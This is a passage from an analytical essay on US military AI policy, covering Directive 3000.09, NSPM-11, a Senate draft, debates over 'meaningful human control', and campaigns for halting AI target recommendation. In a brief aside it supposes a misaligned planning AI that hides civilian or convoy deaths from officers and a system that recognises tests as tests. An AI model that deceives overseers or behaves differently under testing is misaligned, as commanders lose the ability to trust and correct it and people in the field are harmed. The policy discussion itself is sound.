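The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Several kinds are exempt from this review, including supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, setting or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a system on and off.

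When the department reissued the directive, an official said it does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. It also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, which matters more to the commander on the road. Software that recommends a route through the hills therefore needs none of these approvals, although it may put more people in danger than a missile does. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would cover software that selects targets, but probably not software that recommends a relief column's route.

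The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 directs the department to make new commercial models available to its staff within about a month of their public release. It also directs the department to write a right to any lawful use into its contracts, the demand that led to its dispute with Anthropic. The strategy states that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment. That could be true of a particular tool in a particular war, but it depends on the tool, the decision and the state of the staff, and the strategy settles it in advance as a general rule.

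In April 2026 the department also revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The document describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It says the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems, but also warns against over-reliance on AI outputs without human control, according to a summary of the Bloomberg report on the Russian news site Mail.ru. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

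NSPM-11 gave the department until early September to update Directive 3000.09. It requires national security agencies to use AI that people can monitor and correct, and it orders training on the use and limitations of such systems. It treats losing access to AI mainly as a supply problem, to be solved by using several vendors and contracts that stop a company from switching a system off. Its public text does not require anyone to remain able to work without AI. A second vendor protects well against a dispute like the one over Claude but does little against jamming.

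The Senate committee's draft comes closer. It would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Such records might have settled whether AI played a part in the Minab strike. But manual control depends on the skills of the people who take over, and the draft's requirements concern the systems more than those skills. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work against adaptive enemies, but the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

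### What "meaningful human control" asks for

Campaigners and many governments want a stricter standard than appropriate human judgment. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Almost everyone who uses it agrees that an officer who approves whatever appears on her screen does not have such control, but they disagree about what more she would need.

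Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of operations to stay within the "cognitive capacities of users" and every use of force to follow an informed and deliberate decision. A minimum review time for each plan would partly satisfy these demands.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks people can also exercise control earlier. He wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a person is "in the loop", because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver who sets adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes switching it on, but she only supervises if the process is just managing speed and distance. The phrase also sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute, and it distracts from the people who design and test the system. DiNapoli would make meaningful human control the standard for developing, selecting and engaging targets, and would establish it at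 several stages. He believes the Pentagon already does this in a disjointed way.

The American government has resisted a fixed standard for human judgment. It told UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A gun that shoots down missiles in seconds would be useless if someone had to deliberate over each shot. The objection is fair, but no one can violate a standard that varies without limit, and the Arms Control Association notes that the American phrase has never had a clear definition.

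In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and if somebody who understands the system can be held responsible for what it does. These conditions don't depend on the moment of decision or the number of people involved. A misaligned planner that hides deaths in the hills fails however long an officer studies its plans, while a well-aligned one might pass even if she approves them in seconds.

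The disagreement matters for deference because control exercised early is compatible with deferring every time. If designers and testers got the system's aims right, officers could follow it without losing control in this sense, but they would be relying on tests that the system may recognise as tests. Control at the moment of decision gives officers a second chance to catch a fault, but it slows the decision and works only while they can still judge a plan. An officer could meet any of these standards and still be unable to plan when the network fails, so the phrase covers oversight much better than it covers the ability to work without the system.

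### Calls for a halt, and the reply that limits cost lives

Some campaigners want armies to stop using software that recommends targets until better rules exist. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, lasting until armies meet several conditions, including traceable and explainable systems, reliable data, and decisions that are not automated in practice. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations that includes Human Rights Watch, makes the same demand.

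Their case rests on more than the risk of gradual dependence. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are using the battlefield as a testing ground. An attacker who cannot foresee how a system will behave cannot take the precautions the law requires, and withdrawing the system after it fails does not help the people it has already harmed. Data from one war may also be a poor basis for judging how a system will perform in another. The duty to defer assumes that the command knows the AI is better, and these problems give reason to doubt that.

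The argument against a halt is that it would kill people too. NSPM-11 says that AI can protect soldiers and enable precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians". Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk and Riesen's extension of it also support this argument. Hegseth's rule that delay counts as a risk is sound within limits, because a commander who waits for a perfect system is also deciding who dies.

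Moyes and Guyot answer that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. They argue that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh actual harm. Suppose a command strikes 200 targets a year without AI and kills an average of one civilian per strike. With AI it halves the deaths per strike but strikes 1,000 targets, so civilian deaths rise from 200 to 500. Supporters could truthfully cite the lower deaths per strike, and campaigners the higher total. Which figure matters depends on what the 800 extra strikes achieve. If they destroyed launchers that would have killed more than 300 people, the command would have saved lives overall. The White House memorandum gives no figures for the civilians it expects AI to spare, and Article 36's statement gives none for the harm.

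The running example supports a narrower position. The case for a halt is strongest where AI multiplies attacks and nobody counts the dead carefully. It is weak for planning a fuel convoy's route, where a worse plan kills drivers and the software creates no new target. A halt on target recommendation would still allow AI in such planning, so it would not prevent dependence on AI in the rest of the headquarters.

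A binding halt is unlikely soon. In November 2026 the states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision, and activists accused Russia and the United States of weakening the text. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Even a binding treaty would cover weapons that select and engage targets without a person, but not software that recommends a target or a route to an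 officer. Many states have also made broader commitments, including a political declaration on using military AI responsibly, but Human Rights Watch objects that these describe responsibility only in abstract terms.
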